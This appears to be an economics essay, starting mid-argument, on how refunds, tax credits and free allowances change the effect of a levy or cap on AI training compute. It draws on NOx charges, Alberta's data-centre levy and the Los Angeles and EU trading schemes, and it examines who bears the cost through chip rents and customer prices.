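A small group can also coordinate more easily. If three developers cut compute together, the levy they save equals the refund they lose, so the group gains nothing. They would therefore jointly choose to use 10,000 units, the same as without a levy. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner make a similar point about technology: if all the firms in a scheme decided together whether to adopt an invention that worked equally well for all of them, their incentive to adopt it would be no stronger than without a charge. Developers could coordinate this way without a formal agreement, since each could see that its rivals had stopped cutting.

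Evidence on the spread of technology therefore doesn't transfer easily either. *On Refunding of Emission Taxes and Technology Diffusion* (Coria and Mohlin, 2017) finds in a theoretical model that refunds can speed up the adoption of cleaner technology if firms don't try to influence the size of the refund. If they do, adoption may be faster or slower than under an ordinary tax. Frontier developers would have much more influence over the refund than the Swedish plants, most of which had too little to try changing it.

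### Refunds for approved spending

Norway's NOx Fund ties refunds to what companies spend on reducing emissions. Suppose a company pays $10 for each tonne it emits, and a $150 filter would avoid 10 tonnes. The filter saves only $100 in fees, so the company doesn't buy it. If the fund pays $60 of the price, the filter costs the company $90 and becomes worth buying. More generally, a company buys equipment costing m that avoids a tonnes when

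at > m − s

where t is the fee per tonne and s is the fund's contribution. The company now has two reasons to buy equipment, because the fee makes pollution expensive and the contribution makes the equipment cheaper. It still pays the full fee on the pollution from each extra unit it produces, so it also has the normal incentive to produce less.

For the same total reduction in pollution, a spending-based refund needs a lower fee than a levy without a refund, while an output-based refund needs a higher one. Both refunds lead companies to spend more on equipment and cut output less than they would under the cheapest way of achieving that reduction. Either refund can leave output higher than the other, depending on the technology. If emissions rise roughly in line with output, the output-based refund removes nearly all of the incentive to produce less, so the spending-based refund comes closer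 to the cheapest solution.

Companies would prefer different rules. Heavy polluters tend to do better with the spending-based refund, because its fee is lower. The cleanest companies can do better with the output-based refund, and may even earn more than without any policy. Every company is worse off under the spending-based refund than without the policy, because the fund pays only part of the cost of equipment and the company still pays fees on its remaining emissions. These comparisons assume that each company is too small to affect the refund rate.

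A spending-based refund can't make up for a very low charge. France introduced a NOx charge in 1990 and used the revenue to subsidise pollution-control equipment and research. The charge was about 1% of Sweden's, and plants didn't have to measure their emissions continuously. According to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, the French charge had no measurable effect on NOx emissions.

An AI fund copied directly from the Norwegian one would help developers pay for ways to train with fewer operations. This would reduce the compute count, but it would also subsidise the algorithmic progress that lets developers build more capable models with the same chips.

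A refund for safety work is different because safety spending doesn't usually reduce the compute a developer needs. Suppose the government announces that it will refund 40% of approved safety spending. Using another unit of training compute doesn't change this refund, so the effective levy is still $0.5 million and total use falls to 6,667 units. Each extra dollar of approved safety work costs the developer 60 cents. For safety work the developer would have done anyway, the refund is extra cash and affects training no more than a fixed refund would.

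If the government divides all the revenue among developers in proportion to their safety spending, a developer with a third of the spending gets back a third of any extra levy it pays, so its effective levy falls to $0.333 million. Developers would also compete for the money. Even if safety work were worth nothing to A, B and C, each would spend $833 million on it and get $1,250 million back. They would stop there because another dollar of safety spending would raise a developer's refund by only a dollar. Total compute use would be 7,500 units, the same as under an equal split, and the industry would spend $2.5 billion on approved safety work.

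With so much money available, developers would want to count as much of their work as possible as safety, and some safety research does need large training runs. Suppose regulators let developers count 20% of the cost of each unit of training compute as safety spending, and refund half of that amount. Each $1 million unit then brings a $0.1 million refund, so the effective levy falls from $0.5 million to $0.4 million and total use rises from 6,667 units to 7,143. If the whole cost of every unit counted, the refund would cancel the levy and use would return to 10,000 units. The government can limit this effect by not refunding spending on compute, but that would also exclude some useful safety experiments.

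### Credits against another tax

The Canadian province of Alberta has a levy on computing equipment, and companies can subtract what they pay from their provincial income tax. The levy applies to hardware in data centres of at least 75 megawatts, whether companies use it for training, inference or ordinary cloud computing. Alberta's government wants to attract data centres while collecting some revenue from them, and doesn't intend the levy to slow AI development.

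The levy's official rate is up to 2%, but it applies to only part of the equipment's cost. Under the bill that created it, the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025), that part is 45% for the first three years and 15% after that. At the top rate, the operator of a $10,000 piece of equipment therefore pays a levy of $90 a year at first and $30 a year later, according to Mondaq's *Powering The Cloud*.

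Consider two companies that each install $1 billion of new equipment and take all their power from the public grid. Each owes a levy of $9 million a year at first. One has $200 million of taxable income in Alberta, where the corporate tax rate is 8%, according to the tax firm Andersen. The other is making a loss. Leaving aside delays between paying the levy and using the credit, their annual payments are:

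| | Profitable company | Loss-making company |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | $9 million | $9 million |
| Income tax before the credit | $16 million | $0 |
| Credit used | $9 million | $0 |
| Total paid | $16 million | $9 million |
| Total without the levy | $16 million | $0 |

If the profitable company buys another $100 million of equipment, its levy rises by $0.9 million and its income tax falls by the same amount, so its effective levy on the purchase is zero. The loss-making company pays the full $0.9 million.

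The loss-making company can carry its unused credit forward for seven years. If it pays a $9 million levy and recovers the money five years later, and its cost of borrowing is 8.5%, the credit is worth about $6 million when it pays the levy. The effective levy is then about a third of the official one. But the province doesn't pay out unused credits in cash. Mondaq notes that data-centre operators can claim large tax deductions for new equipment and may report losses for years, so some credits will expire.

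The levy therefore works like a minimum tax. Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, defended it on those grounds in November 2026. He said that if foreign companies moved their profits out of the province to avoid income tax, "they'll pay a data centre levy instead" (Palliser Post, *Alberta minister defends data centre levy as opposition raises cost concerns*, 2026).

The levy has been in force since January 2026, but it's too early to see how companies respond. The first assessment covers equipment available for use at the end of 2026, and the original bill gives operators until the end of February 2028 to pay. The bill also lets the government agree on a different payment schedule with a company for up to 25 years, as long as the total isn't lower than under the normal formula. A company that postponed its payments would pay less in real terms.

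Alberta's government has already adjusted the rules. The original law set a minimum rate of 1% for data centres connected to the grid. In March 2026 the government proposed a zero rate for off-grid power, as the Government of Alberta's *Bill 17 Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026) explains. In late November it excluded equipment used only for cryptocurrency mining from the levy calculation and backdated the change to January, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta excludes qualifying cryptocurrency mining equipment from data centre levy calculations* (2026). Equipment that also does other computing during the year still counts.

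A similar credit for a training levy would affect developers very unevenly. Suppose A owes enough income tax to use its whole credit, while B and C are making losses and don't expect to use theirs. A would keep using 5,000 units, B would fall to 2,000 and C to 1,333. The total would be 8,333 units, so the levy would lose half its original effect, and the remaining reduction would come entirely from A's smaller rivals.

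A would need a large income tax bill to escape the levy completely. It would owe a $2.5 billion levy on its 5,000 units. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, it would need about $11.9 billion of taxable profit to owe that much income tax. Google and Meta could probably use such a credit, but a developer like OpenAI would bear the levy in full until it had enough taxable profit.

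## Do free allowances weaken a cap on training compute?

Free allowances don't weaken a cap if the government fixes their total number and enforces the limit. If it issues 6,667 allowances, developers use at most 6,667 units of compute, however it hands the allowances out. A levy limits training only through the price of the next unit, so a refund that grows with compute use weakens it. Under a cap, a bad allocation rule can still multiply the allowance price and shift training from one developer to another. And the limit disappears if the government issues more allowances whenever developers use more compute, which is how the main formula in one recent AI proposal works.

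### Why a free allowance still has a price

An allowance that cost a developer nothing is still worth $0.5 million if another developer will pay that much for it. Using it means giving up the sale. If a developer gets F free allowances, uses x units and trades the difference at a price p, its profit is

v(x) − cx − p(x − F) = v(x) − (c + p)x + pF

The free allowances are worth the same amount, pF, at every x, so like a fixed refund, they don't affect the choice of x.

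Suppose the government gives A 5,000 of the 6,667 allowances, enough to cover everything A used before the cap, and gives B 1,000 and C 667. A's last few units earn only slightly more than the $1 million each costs to run, so A makes more by selling the allowances for them at $0.5 million each. A uses 3,333 units and sells 1,667 allowances for $833 million. B and C buy them, and B uses 2,000 units and C uses 1,333, as they would if the government had auctioned all the allowances.

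The economist David Montgomery showed in 1972 that, under certain conditions, the initial allocation of pollution permits affects neither the environmental result nor the total cost. Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property and explain that it is politically appealing because a legislature can hand out allowances to win support without changing either outcome.

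The conditions are demanding. Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, list costless trading, full information and perfect competition. If each extra trade costs more to arrange than the last, for instance, firms trade too little and their use stays closer to their initial allowances. Such costs would probably matter little for frontier developers. In the Los Angeles pollution market they studied, brokers charged about 1–3% of a trade's value. At 3%, the fee on a $0.5 million allowance is $15,000, or 1% of the full price of a unit of compute.

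A shortage of cash could matter much more. Suppose each developer spends all the money it can raise on compute, and the government gives half the allowances to A and auctions the rest. A can now spend the value of its free allowances as well as its $5 billion. The allowance price rises to $1 million, and A uses 4,167 units, B 1,500 and C 1,000. The total is still 6,667, but A gets a quarter more compute than it would under a full auction.

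### The same bad rule under a levy and under a cap

Many trading schemes don't fix a firm's free allocation for good. They update it, recalculating the allocation from recent use or output. Suppose each unit of compute used this year earns a developer a share a of an allowance next year, and the developer values a dollar next year at d dollars today. If the allowance price stays at p, the effective price of using an allowance now is

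p − dap = p(1 − da)

With a at 0.8 and d at 0.9, the effective price is 28% of the market price. At $0.5 million an allowance, developers would therefore want far more than 6,667 units. They bid the market price p up to 0.5/0.28, or about $1.79 million, which brings the effective price back to $0.5 million.

A levy has no such correction, because the government sets the rate and leaves it there. The table compares the two policies when developers get back 80% of what they use or pay:

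| Rule for returning the value | Total units under a $0.5 million levy | Allowance price under a 6,667-unit cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 6,667 | $0.5 million |
| 80% of own use, next year | 8,772 | $1.79 million |
| 80% of own use, same year | 9,091 | $2.5 million |

If all three developers discount the future equally, updating changes what they pay but not how much each one trains. With 80% of the allowances free, they have to buy the other 1,333 from the government each year. These cost $2.4 billion with updating and $667 million without it, because the developers give up part of the value of their future allowances by bidding more for this year's.

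Developers probably wouldn't discount equally, though, because a young company that might not survive to collect next year's allowances will give them less weight. If d is 0.95 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for C, the allowance price settles at about $1.75 million. C then uses 1,131 units instead of 1,333, and A uses 3,522 instead of 3,333.

High allowance prices also put pressure on the government to loosen the cap. Suppose it promises to sell extra allowances at $1 million each to stop prices from rising further. Once the price reaches that ceiling, the policy works like a levy with a bad refund rule. Under the same updating rule, the effective price is $0.28 million, and total use rises to about 7,800 units.

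Los Angeles ended up with something similar after permit prices rose suddenly during California's electricity crisis in 2000. The regulator took power companies out of the market. From January 2001, it charged them $7.50 for each pound of nitrogen oxides they emitted above their allocation, according to Fowlie and Perloff.

### Training more to earn a bigger share

Grandfathering avoids the problem with updating by basing free allowances on compute use in a fixed past period. That period has to be over before developers learn it will be used. If they learn that this year's compute use will decide their allowances for years to come, they have a strong reason to use more compute now.

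Suppose the government announces that it will give away all 6,667 allowances in each of the next five years, in proportion to each developer's use this year. At $0.5 million each and a discount factor of 0.9, those allowances are worth $12.3 billion today. If the three developers compete for shares, they will use about 17,900 units this year instead of 10,000. A chip shortage would make the increase smaller, but some of the extra training would have almost no value apart from the allowances it earned.

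When the Los Angeles regulator adopted its scheme in 1993, it let each facility choose its year of highest production between 1989 and 1992 as its baseline. A similar baseline would quickly become outdated in AI. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a two-year-old baseline would reflect runs about one twenty-fifth the size of today's. Companies that were large then would get most of the allowances, and newer ones would get few. The newer companies would press for the baseline to be updated, and updating it would bring back the incentive to train more.

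Entrants have no past use. In Los Angeles they had to buy permits, although some clean companies that created jobs could draw on a special reserve. Giving entrants free allowances subsidises entry, and taking allowances away from firms that close subsidises staying open. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, cite studies of both effects. Some argue that reserves for new entrants distort investment in power plants. Another compares possible schemes for American cement and finds that closure rules would keep old, inefficient plants running too long.

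Under a cap, these subsidies don't raise total compute. Suppose C would close without free allowances. If it closed, A and B would use all 6,667 units, and the allowance price would fall to $0.2 million. If C stays open to keep its allowances, the price is $0.5 million, but the total is still 6,667 units. Under a levy, a refund that kept C open would add 1,333 units to the total.

### When only a few developers trade

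The analysis so far is based on the assumption that no developer can influence the allowance price. But with only a handful of frontier labs in the market, a large one could move the price by deciding how much to buy or sell. The economist Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that when a firm has this power, the initial allocation of allowances affects the outcome.

Suppose A knows how its trades affect the price, while B and C simply respond to it. If A has allowances to sell, it earns more by holding some back, as a monopolist would. If it needs to buy, it does better to buy fewer and keep the price down. Writing p′(x) for the rise in price when A uses one more unit, A chooses the x at which

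v′(x) = c + p + p′(x)(x − F)

Only when A's free allocation equals what it would use in a competitive market does the last term vanish. If B and C receive all the allowances that A does not, the results are:

| Free allowances given to A | A uses | B uses | C uses | Allowance price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,546 | 2,472 | 1,648 | $0.21 million |
| 3,333 | 3,333 | 2,000 | 1,333 | $0.50 million |
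| 5,000 | 4,064 | 1,562 | 1,041 | $0.92 million |

Total use is 6,667 in each case, apart from rounding. In the last row, though, A gains $1.23 million from its last unit of compute, while B and C would each gain $1.92 million from one more. Giving a dominant developer more allowances than it needs, perhaps to win its support for the cap, therefore leaves its rivals with less compute.

The table leaves out the market for AI products. A developer that gains customers when its rivals fall behind might hold on to allowances it doesn't use, which would keep total training below the cap. Something like this may have happened in California. Fowlie and Perloff cite research by Jonathan Kolstad and Frank Wolak with strong evidence that some power companies used their permit purchases to raise electricity prices in 2000 and 2001.

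A government could limit how many allowances one company may hold, or make allowances expire every year so that nobody can stockpile them. Los Angeles permits couldn't be saved for later years, and that evidently didn't solve the problem.

### A proposed AI cap that depends on use

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for AI companies to cut energy use and help smaller companies and academics compete. The scheme covers only inference, because Bornstein and Bedi think a blanket cap that included training would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". But a government could apply the same allocation formula to training, where it would have the same flaw.

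Allowances in the scheme are free and measured in power. The number a company gets is

A = O × B × C

where O is its output, B is a benchmark for how much power a FLOP should need, and C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, that the regulator can adjust for each company. (A and C here are not the developers of the earlier example.) This is called benchmarking, and in heavy industry it works roughly as the name suggests. A steelmaker gets allowances for each tonne of steel it makes, based on the emissions of an efficient plant. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi count output as the number of FLOP the company itself performs.

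They also offer a proof that the scheme reduces computation. In their model, performance improves with the number of FLOP x at a rate set by a constant k. Each FLOP costs a to run, and the allowance for it sells for b. The company's best choice is

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

Without the scheme, b drops out of the formula and x is larger. The company's free allocation doesn't appear in the result because it is a fixed number in the proof. This is the independence property again, and the algebra is correct.

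The allocation formula doesn't give a fixed number, however. If a company needs E units of power per FLOP, another FLOP uses up E allowances and brings in BC new ones. With an allowance price of p, the charge for one more FLOP is

p(E − BC)

A company that exactly meets its benchmark pays nothing for extra computation. One that beats its benchmark gets paid for it.

Putting this charge into Bornstein and Bedi's model can reverse their result. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.5, a company with a fixed allocation uses 18% fewer FLOP than it would without the scheme. But if each FLOP earns the company 1.2 times the allowances that the FLOP needs, the charge becomes −0.1 and the company uses about 5% more FLOP than without the scheme.

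The formula also does not limit the total number of allowances. If every company doubles its computation, the regulator gives out twice as many. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and say this will reduce the number of FLOP. But a lower benchmark only requires companies to use less power for each FLOP. They can still perform more FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes, which reward firms for beating a baseline without limiting the total, and their formula belongs with the credit programmes.

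The formula also rewards only some kinds of efficiency. A company that installs better chips needs less power per FLOP and gains allowances to sell. A company whose new algorithm answers the same questions with half the FLOP needs half as many allowances but receives half as many. If it was already beating its benchmark, it loses half its surplus. Bornstein and Bedi hold up the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of efficiency, largely because of algorithmic advances like this.

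They suggest allocating free allowances much as the European Union does, based on a two-year rolling average of output. The regulator would then know the number of allowances before the year began, so each year would have a real cap. But past use would set the level of that cap. If the average company exactly met its benchmark, total computation would stay near the average of the previous two years. If the average company needed 10% less power than its benchmark allowed, the total could grow by about 7% a year.

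The average also delays the reward for extra use. Each FLOP performed now would raise a company's allocation by half of BC in each of the next two years. If d is 0.9 and the allowance price is steady, the charge becomes p(E − 0.855BC), so a company that exactly met its benchmark would pay about 15% of the full allowance cost. That is much better than no charge, but companies would still gain future allowances by computing more today.

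To keep the limit firm, the regulator could set the total first and scale everyone's allocation down to fit. The EU does this for industrial plants. In 2013 it multiplied their free allocations by 0.9427, and the factor then fell each year.

### Tests in Los Angeles and Europe

Regulators tend to give more free allowances to companies that already pollute more, so the usual correlation between allowances and emissions is weak evidence that free allowances increase emissions. A good test needs differences in allocation that are unrelated to a company's expected emissions.

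The Los Angeles scheme created such differences by accident. From 1994, it gave facilities free permits to emit nitrogen oxides, with fewer each year. To avoid a rush for permits every December, the regulator randomly put each facility on a January or a July cycle. A facility on the July cycle kept its higher allocation for six months longer, so it had about 13% more permits in the first half of each year.

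Fowlie and Perloff compared 360 facilities. In an ordinary regression, a facility with 10% more permits emitted 4–5% more. When they used only the random differences in permits, they found no statistically significant effect. The version published in 2013 covers 376 firms and reaches the same conclusion, but its margins of error are so wide that some sizeable effects remain possible, according to J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*.

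The Los Angeles test also covers only short-run choices. Both groups received the same number of permits over the life of the scheme, so the test can't show whether a permanently larger allocation changes what a company builds. A developer planning a new data centre would care about its allocation over several years.

A larger change came in 2013, when power companies in most EU countries lost most of their free carbon allowances. Companies in eight countries, mainly in eastern Europe, kept a significant share of theirs under an exemption. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) uses data from 2009 to 2017 to compare 304 companies in countries that switched to auctions with 81 in countries that kept free allocation.

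Before matching, companies in the first group appeared to cut their emissions by 10–14% relative to the second. After Zaklan matched companies with similar past emissions, the estimated cut was about 6% and no longer statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 17% cut to an 8% increase. Larger companies made up for their lost allowances mainly by buying more. The smallest quarter of companies seemed to cut emissions by about 19%, perhaps because trading was harder for them, but they produced less than 1% of the sector's emissions.

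Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024) reproduced these results in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)* and then varied the method. They agree that the data don't reject independence, but consider the estimates too imprecise to show that it holds. The result for small companies mostly disappeared when they moved the cutoff for "small". When they classified companies by the free allowances each received, instead of by country, the sign of the effect reversed in most of their regressions.

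Both tests are therefore consistent with the theory but don't strongly confirm it. They also come from markets with hundreds of participants, so they provide little evidence about hoarding among five AI labs.

The clearest evidence that allocation rules can change behaviour comes from European cement. From 2013 to 2020, an EU plant lost half its free allowances if its output the year before was below 50% of its historical level. It lost three quarters of them if output was below 25%, and all of them if output was below 10%. The EU meant to stop giving full allocations to plants that were barely running.

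Branger and colleagues show why a plant might produce more just to stay above a threshold. A plant that used to make 1 million tonnes a year of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, might expect to sell only 400,000. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches 50% of its former output and keeps allowances worth €2.9 million. The carbon emissions from the extra clinker cost it about €0.6 million, so it comes out ahead if it loses less than about €2.3 million on making and selling that clinker.

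Many plants seem to have done this. The researchers estimated that 246 plants made 6.4 million tonnes more in 2012 than they would have without the thresholds, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 10.2 million. The excess was 5% of EU output. Output was 28% higher than expected in Spain and 56% higher in Greece, where the construction slump had left many plants close to a threshold. In the countries with the weakest demand, 50 plants were expected to lose allowances, but only 20 did. Companies exported the surplus, moved production between plants or put more clinker in their cement.

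The estimates depend on a model of what companies would otherwise have produced, and on the assumption that the rule didn't affect cement prices. But the number of plants just above the thresholds jumped in 2012, and company executives confirmed the practice in interviews. The practice let the industry keep 14.8 million allowances it would otherwise have lost. The thresholds cut free allocation by only 4%, while an allocation that followed output would have cut it by 32%, according to Branger and colleagues.

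A training cap with the same thresholds would create the same temptation. Suppose A used to train on 5,000 units, gets 3,333 free allowances a year, and now has good uses for only 2,000 units. If it used another 500, it would reach the 50% threshold and keep 1,667 of next year's allowances, which are worth $750 million today at a discount factor of 0.9. The extra units would also cost $750 million, including the allowances for them, so anything A earned from the extra training would be profit.

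## Who bears the cost of a levy or cap?

The developers who pay a levy may not bear all of its cost. If the levy leads them to buy less compute, chipmakers and cloud companies may have to lower their prices. Developers may also charge their customers more. The earlier calculations left out both responses by assuming that a developer could always buy a unit of compute for $1 million.

Chips are currently scarce, so suppliers would probably bear most of a levy on all AI compute. A levy on training alone would fall more heavily on developers, because suppliers could rent the same chips out for inference.

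### How buyers and suppliers split a levy

The split depends on how strongly each side responds to price. Let eD be the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1%, and eS the percentage by which suppliers offer more. For a small levy, the share that buyers bear is

eS/(eS + eD)

and suppliers bear the rest. The side that responds less to price bears more of the cost.

Suppose the elasticity of supply (eS) is 0.5 and the elasticity of demand (eD) is 1, so buyers bear a third of the levy. If the levy is $30,000 on a unit that costs $1 million, buyers pay $10,000 more, a rise of 1%, and use 1% less. Suppliers receive $20,000 less, a fall of 2%, so they also offer 1% less.

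The formula is less accurate for large levies. With a levy of $0.5 million a unit and the same elasticities, buyers bear about 39% of it. They pay $1.20 million a unit, of which suppliers keep $0.70 million. The three developers' total use falls to about 8,350 units, compared with 6,667 in the earlier example, where suppliers never lowered their price.

Who bears the cost of a tax doesn't depend on which side sends the money to the government. *A Novel IaaS Tax Model as Leverage Towards Green Cloud Computing* (2025) notes that even if the customer pays the tax on rented computing, the provider bears part of it by receiving a lower price.

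### How quickly chip supply can respond

Rents for Nvidia's H200 chip rose 160% between January and October this year, and rents for the B200 rose 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January.

New factories take years to build. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and expects its spending to keep rising, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. But an advanced-chip factory it has just announced will not begin mass production until the first half of 2028, as 张雅琦 reports in *台积电法说会*.

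How the cost is split depends on how much a change in price would alter deliveries. Over the next few months, it would probably alter them very little, even though supply is still growing quickly. NVIDIA reported that its revenue roughly doubled in the year to October.

Suppliers also have plenty of room to cut prices. Nvidia's operating income in its latest quarter was $77.5 billion, or 67% of its $115.8 billion revenue. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter, up from 59.5% a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*.

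According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Nvidia has committed to buying $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity for future chips. It expects to fulfil $203 billion of those commitments in the financial year that begins in early 2027. If a levy reduced demand that year, Nvidia would have a strong reason to lower its prices and sell the chips anyway.

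High margins don't guarantee that suppliers would bear a levy in the long run. Once supply can expand, a monopolist with constant production costs and straight-line demand passes half of a levy on to buyers. In a competitive industry with constant costs, buyers bear all of it. If a permanent levy made chips less profitable, suppliers would build fewer factories, and prices would partly recover. With a supply elasticity (eS) of 4 and a demand elasticity (eD) of 1, for instance, buyers would bear 80% of the levy.

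The recent fall in some chip rents may not lower costs for frontier developers. Contract rents for two of Nvidia's newest products fell 10% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. But Elon Musk said SpaceX was seeing significant price increases for large blocks of chips with fast networking, the kind frontier training needs.

### Taxing all compute or only training

Frontier training uses only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five split their compute as OpenAI did that year, about half of their share went to research and training.

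Suppose the market has 50,000 units of compute a year. Developers A, B and C together use 10,000 for training and 10,000 for inference, and other companies use the remaining 30,000. The number of chips is fixed, suppliers rent out compute at $1 million a unit, and demand for each use has an elasticity of 1.

If the government charges $0.5 million a unit on all compute, the rent falls to $0.5 million. Users still pay $1 million in total, so they use as much as before. The government collects $25 billion a year, all of it at the suppliers' expense.

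If the levy covers only training, suppliers can shift chips to other uses. A small fall in rent is enough to make other users take the chips that developers stop using for training. From the developers' point of view, the supply of training compute is therefore much more elastic than the supply of chips. If T is training use, O is all other use and eO is the demand elasticity of those other uses, the supply elasticity for training is

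(eS × (T + O) + eO × O)/T

With a fixed number of chips, eS is zero and this comes to 40,000/10,000, or 4. Developers would bear 80% of a small levy on training, and they bear 86% of a $0.5 million levy. The table compares this with the earlier example, in which rents never fall (figures rounded):

| | Training levy, rents never fall | Training levy, fixed number of chips | Levy on all compute, fixed number of chips |
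|---|---|---|---|
| Units used for training | 6,667 | 6,993 | 10,000 |
| Rent per unit | $1 million | $0.93 million | $0.50 million |
| Levy the developers pay | $3.33 billion | $3.50 billion | $10 billion |
| Developers' loss before a refund | $4.05 billion | $2.85 billion | $0 |
| Result after a full, fixed refund | Loss of $0.72 billion | Gain of $0.64 billion | Gain of $10 billion |

In the middle column, the rent per unit falls by only $0.07 million, but across all 50,000 units suppliers lose $3.5 billion, as much as the government collects. The developers' loss is smaller than their levy bill plus the value of the training they give up, because they also pay less for chips, including those they use for inference. Other companies save about $2.2 billion from the lower rent.

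Developers as a group therefore gain if they get all the revenue back while suppliers bear part of the levy. With a fixed number of chips, a government could compensate developers for the training levy by returning about 82% of the revenue. They would need no compensation for the levy on all compute, so any refund would transfer money to them from chip suppliers. As supply adjusted over time, the result would move towards the first column, and a full refund would no longer quite cover developers' losses.

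A cap of 6,993 units on training, with auctioned allowances, would have the same effects as the training levy. A cap on all compute could hurt suppliers much more than a levy. If the government allowed only 40,000 of the 50,000 units, a fifth of the chips would sit idle, and suppliers would compete for customers until rents fell to the cost of running a chip. If that cost is $0.1 million a unit, users would pay $1.25 million a unit, including $1.15 million for the allowance. Most of the income suppliers had been earning would go to the government or to the companies that received free allowances.

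Restrictions on chip sales to China have a similar effect. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Resellers collect the difference, but they bear the costs and risks of getting the chips into the country.

### Developers that own chips or have long contracts

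A fall in rents helps only developers that rent at the current price. Suppose A uses 10,000 units, half for training and half for inference, under the levy on all compute. It pays $5 billion a year and gets a fixed refund of the same amount. Its overall result depends on how it gets its chips:

| How A gets its chips | Levy | Change from lower rents | Refund | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
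| Rents at the current price | −$5 billion | +$5 billion | +$5 billion | +$5 billion |
| Rents at a price fixed by contract | −$5 billion | $0 | +$5 billion | $0 |
| Owns what it uses | −$5 billion | $0 | +$5 billion | $0 |
| Owns twice what it uses and rents out the rest | −$5 billion | −$5 billion | +$5 billion | −$5 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, as well as companies that use Google's own models. Google would therefore lose as a supplier even if a refund covered its losses as a developer.

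OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*), so it might have to pay the levy for years before its rents fell. Anthropic also has large commitments to its suppliers, and its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so it could find it hard to pass a levy on to either group.

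Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic, but they also own shares in it, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If a levy and refund moved money from cloud companies to Anthropic, Amazon and Google would recover part of their loss through their shares.

Faivre and Cen note that a percentage tax on purchases of data-centre compute would encourage large companies to build their own data centres, because they would then have no purchase to tax. They suggest a charge per unit of compute that also covers a company's internal use.

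### Why customers may notice little at first

A developer trains a model before it sells access to it. Let p be the price of a query, m the cost of serving it, q(p) the number of queries customers buy at that price, and F the cost of training, including the levy. The developer's profit is

(p − m)q(p) − F

A training levy raises the developer's fixed cost, F, but it doesn't change which price earns the most. If a higher price had been more profitable, the developer would already have charged it.

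In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, and spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the company's filing. A 50% levy on the compute for training, research and internal use would have cost Anthropic about $3 billion if it had used the same amount of compute, but would not have raised the cost of serving each query. The same levy on inference would have raised that cost by about half.

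In *Position* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell to final users. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to the cost of every dollar's worth of tokens, giving companies an immediate reason to raise prices. How much of the tax they would pass on to customers is unknown, and Irwin and colleagues call for research into how sensitive customers are to AI prices.

A training levy could help customers at first. If it led Anthropic to move some scarce chips from training to inference, the company could serve more customers, lower prices or relax usage limits. In the example with a fixed number of chips, the developers' inference compute grows by 7.5%.

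Customers would bear more of the cost later. With less training, new models would arrive more slowly or be less capable. A developer that couldn't recover its higher training costs might also leave the market, and others might never enter. In a standard model where identical firms choose how much to sell and demand is linear, going from three firms to two raises the markup over serving costs by a third. A refund that kept the third firm in business would prevent that increase.

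Whether higher prices for customers are a problem depends on the levy's purpose. Faivre and Cen point out that higher prices can be useful when harm grows with use, because people then use the model less. If the harm comes from training the model, a levy can reduce it without customers paying more.

### Is a compute tax always a bad tax?

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, argues that a compute tax is a bad tax whatever its rate. The argument starts from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Under their assumptions, a government that needs revenue should tax consumption, not the inputs businesses use in production. Taxing inputs leads companies to produce less from the same resources, so there is less to share out. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else.

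Albrecht also objects that chips and data centres are capital, much of which can move. If investors can easily put their money elsewhere, they will invest less in the country with the tax until returns there recover. Workers there will earn lower wages because they have less equipment to work with.

The third objection is that governments should perhaps subsidize compute. When one company trains a model or makes more chips, others may learn from it and cut their own costs without paying for what they learned. Cheaper compute also helps people in other industries invent things, and compute producers earn nothing from those inventions. Albrecht is cautious about this argument because much of what is learned from making chips may stay inside Nvidia, and nobody knows how to set such a subsidy well.

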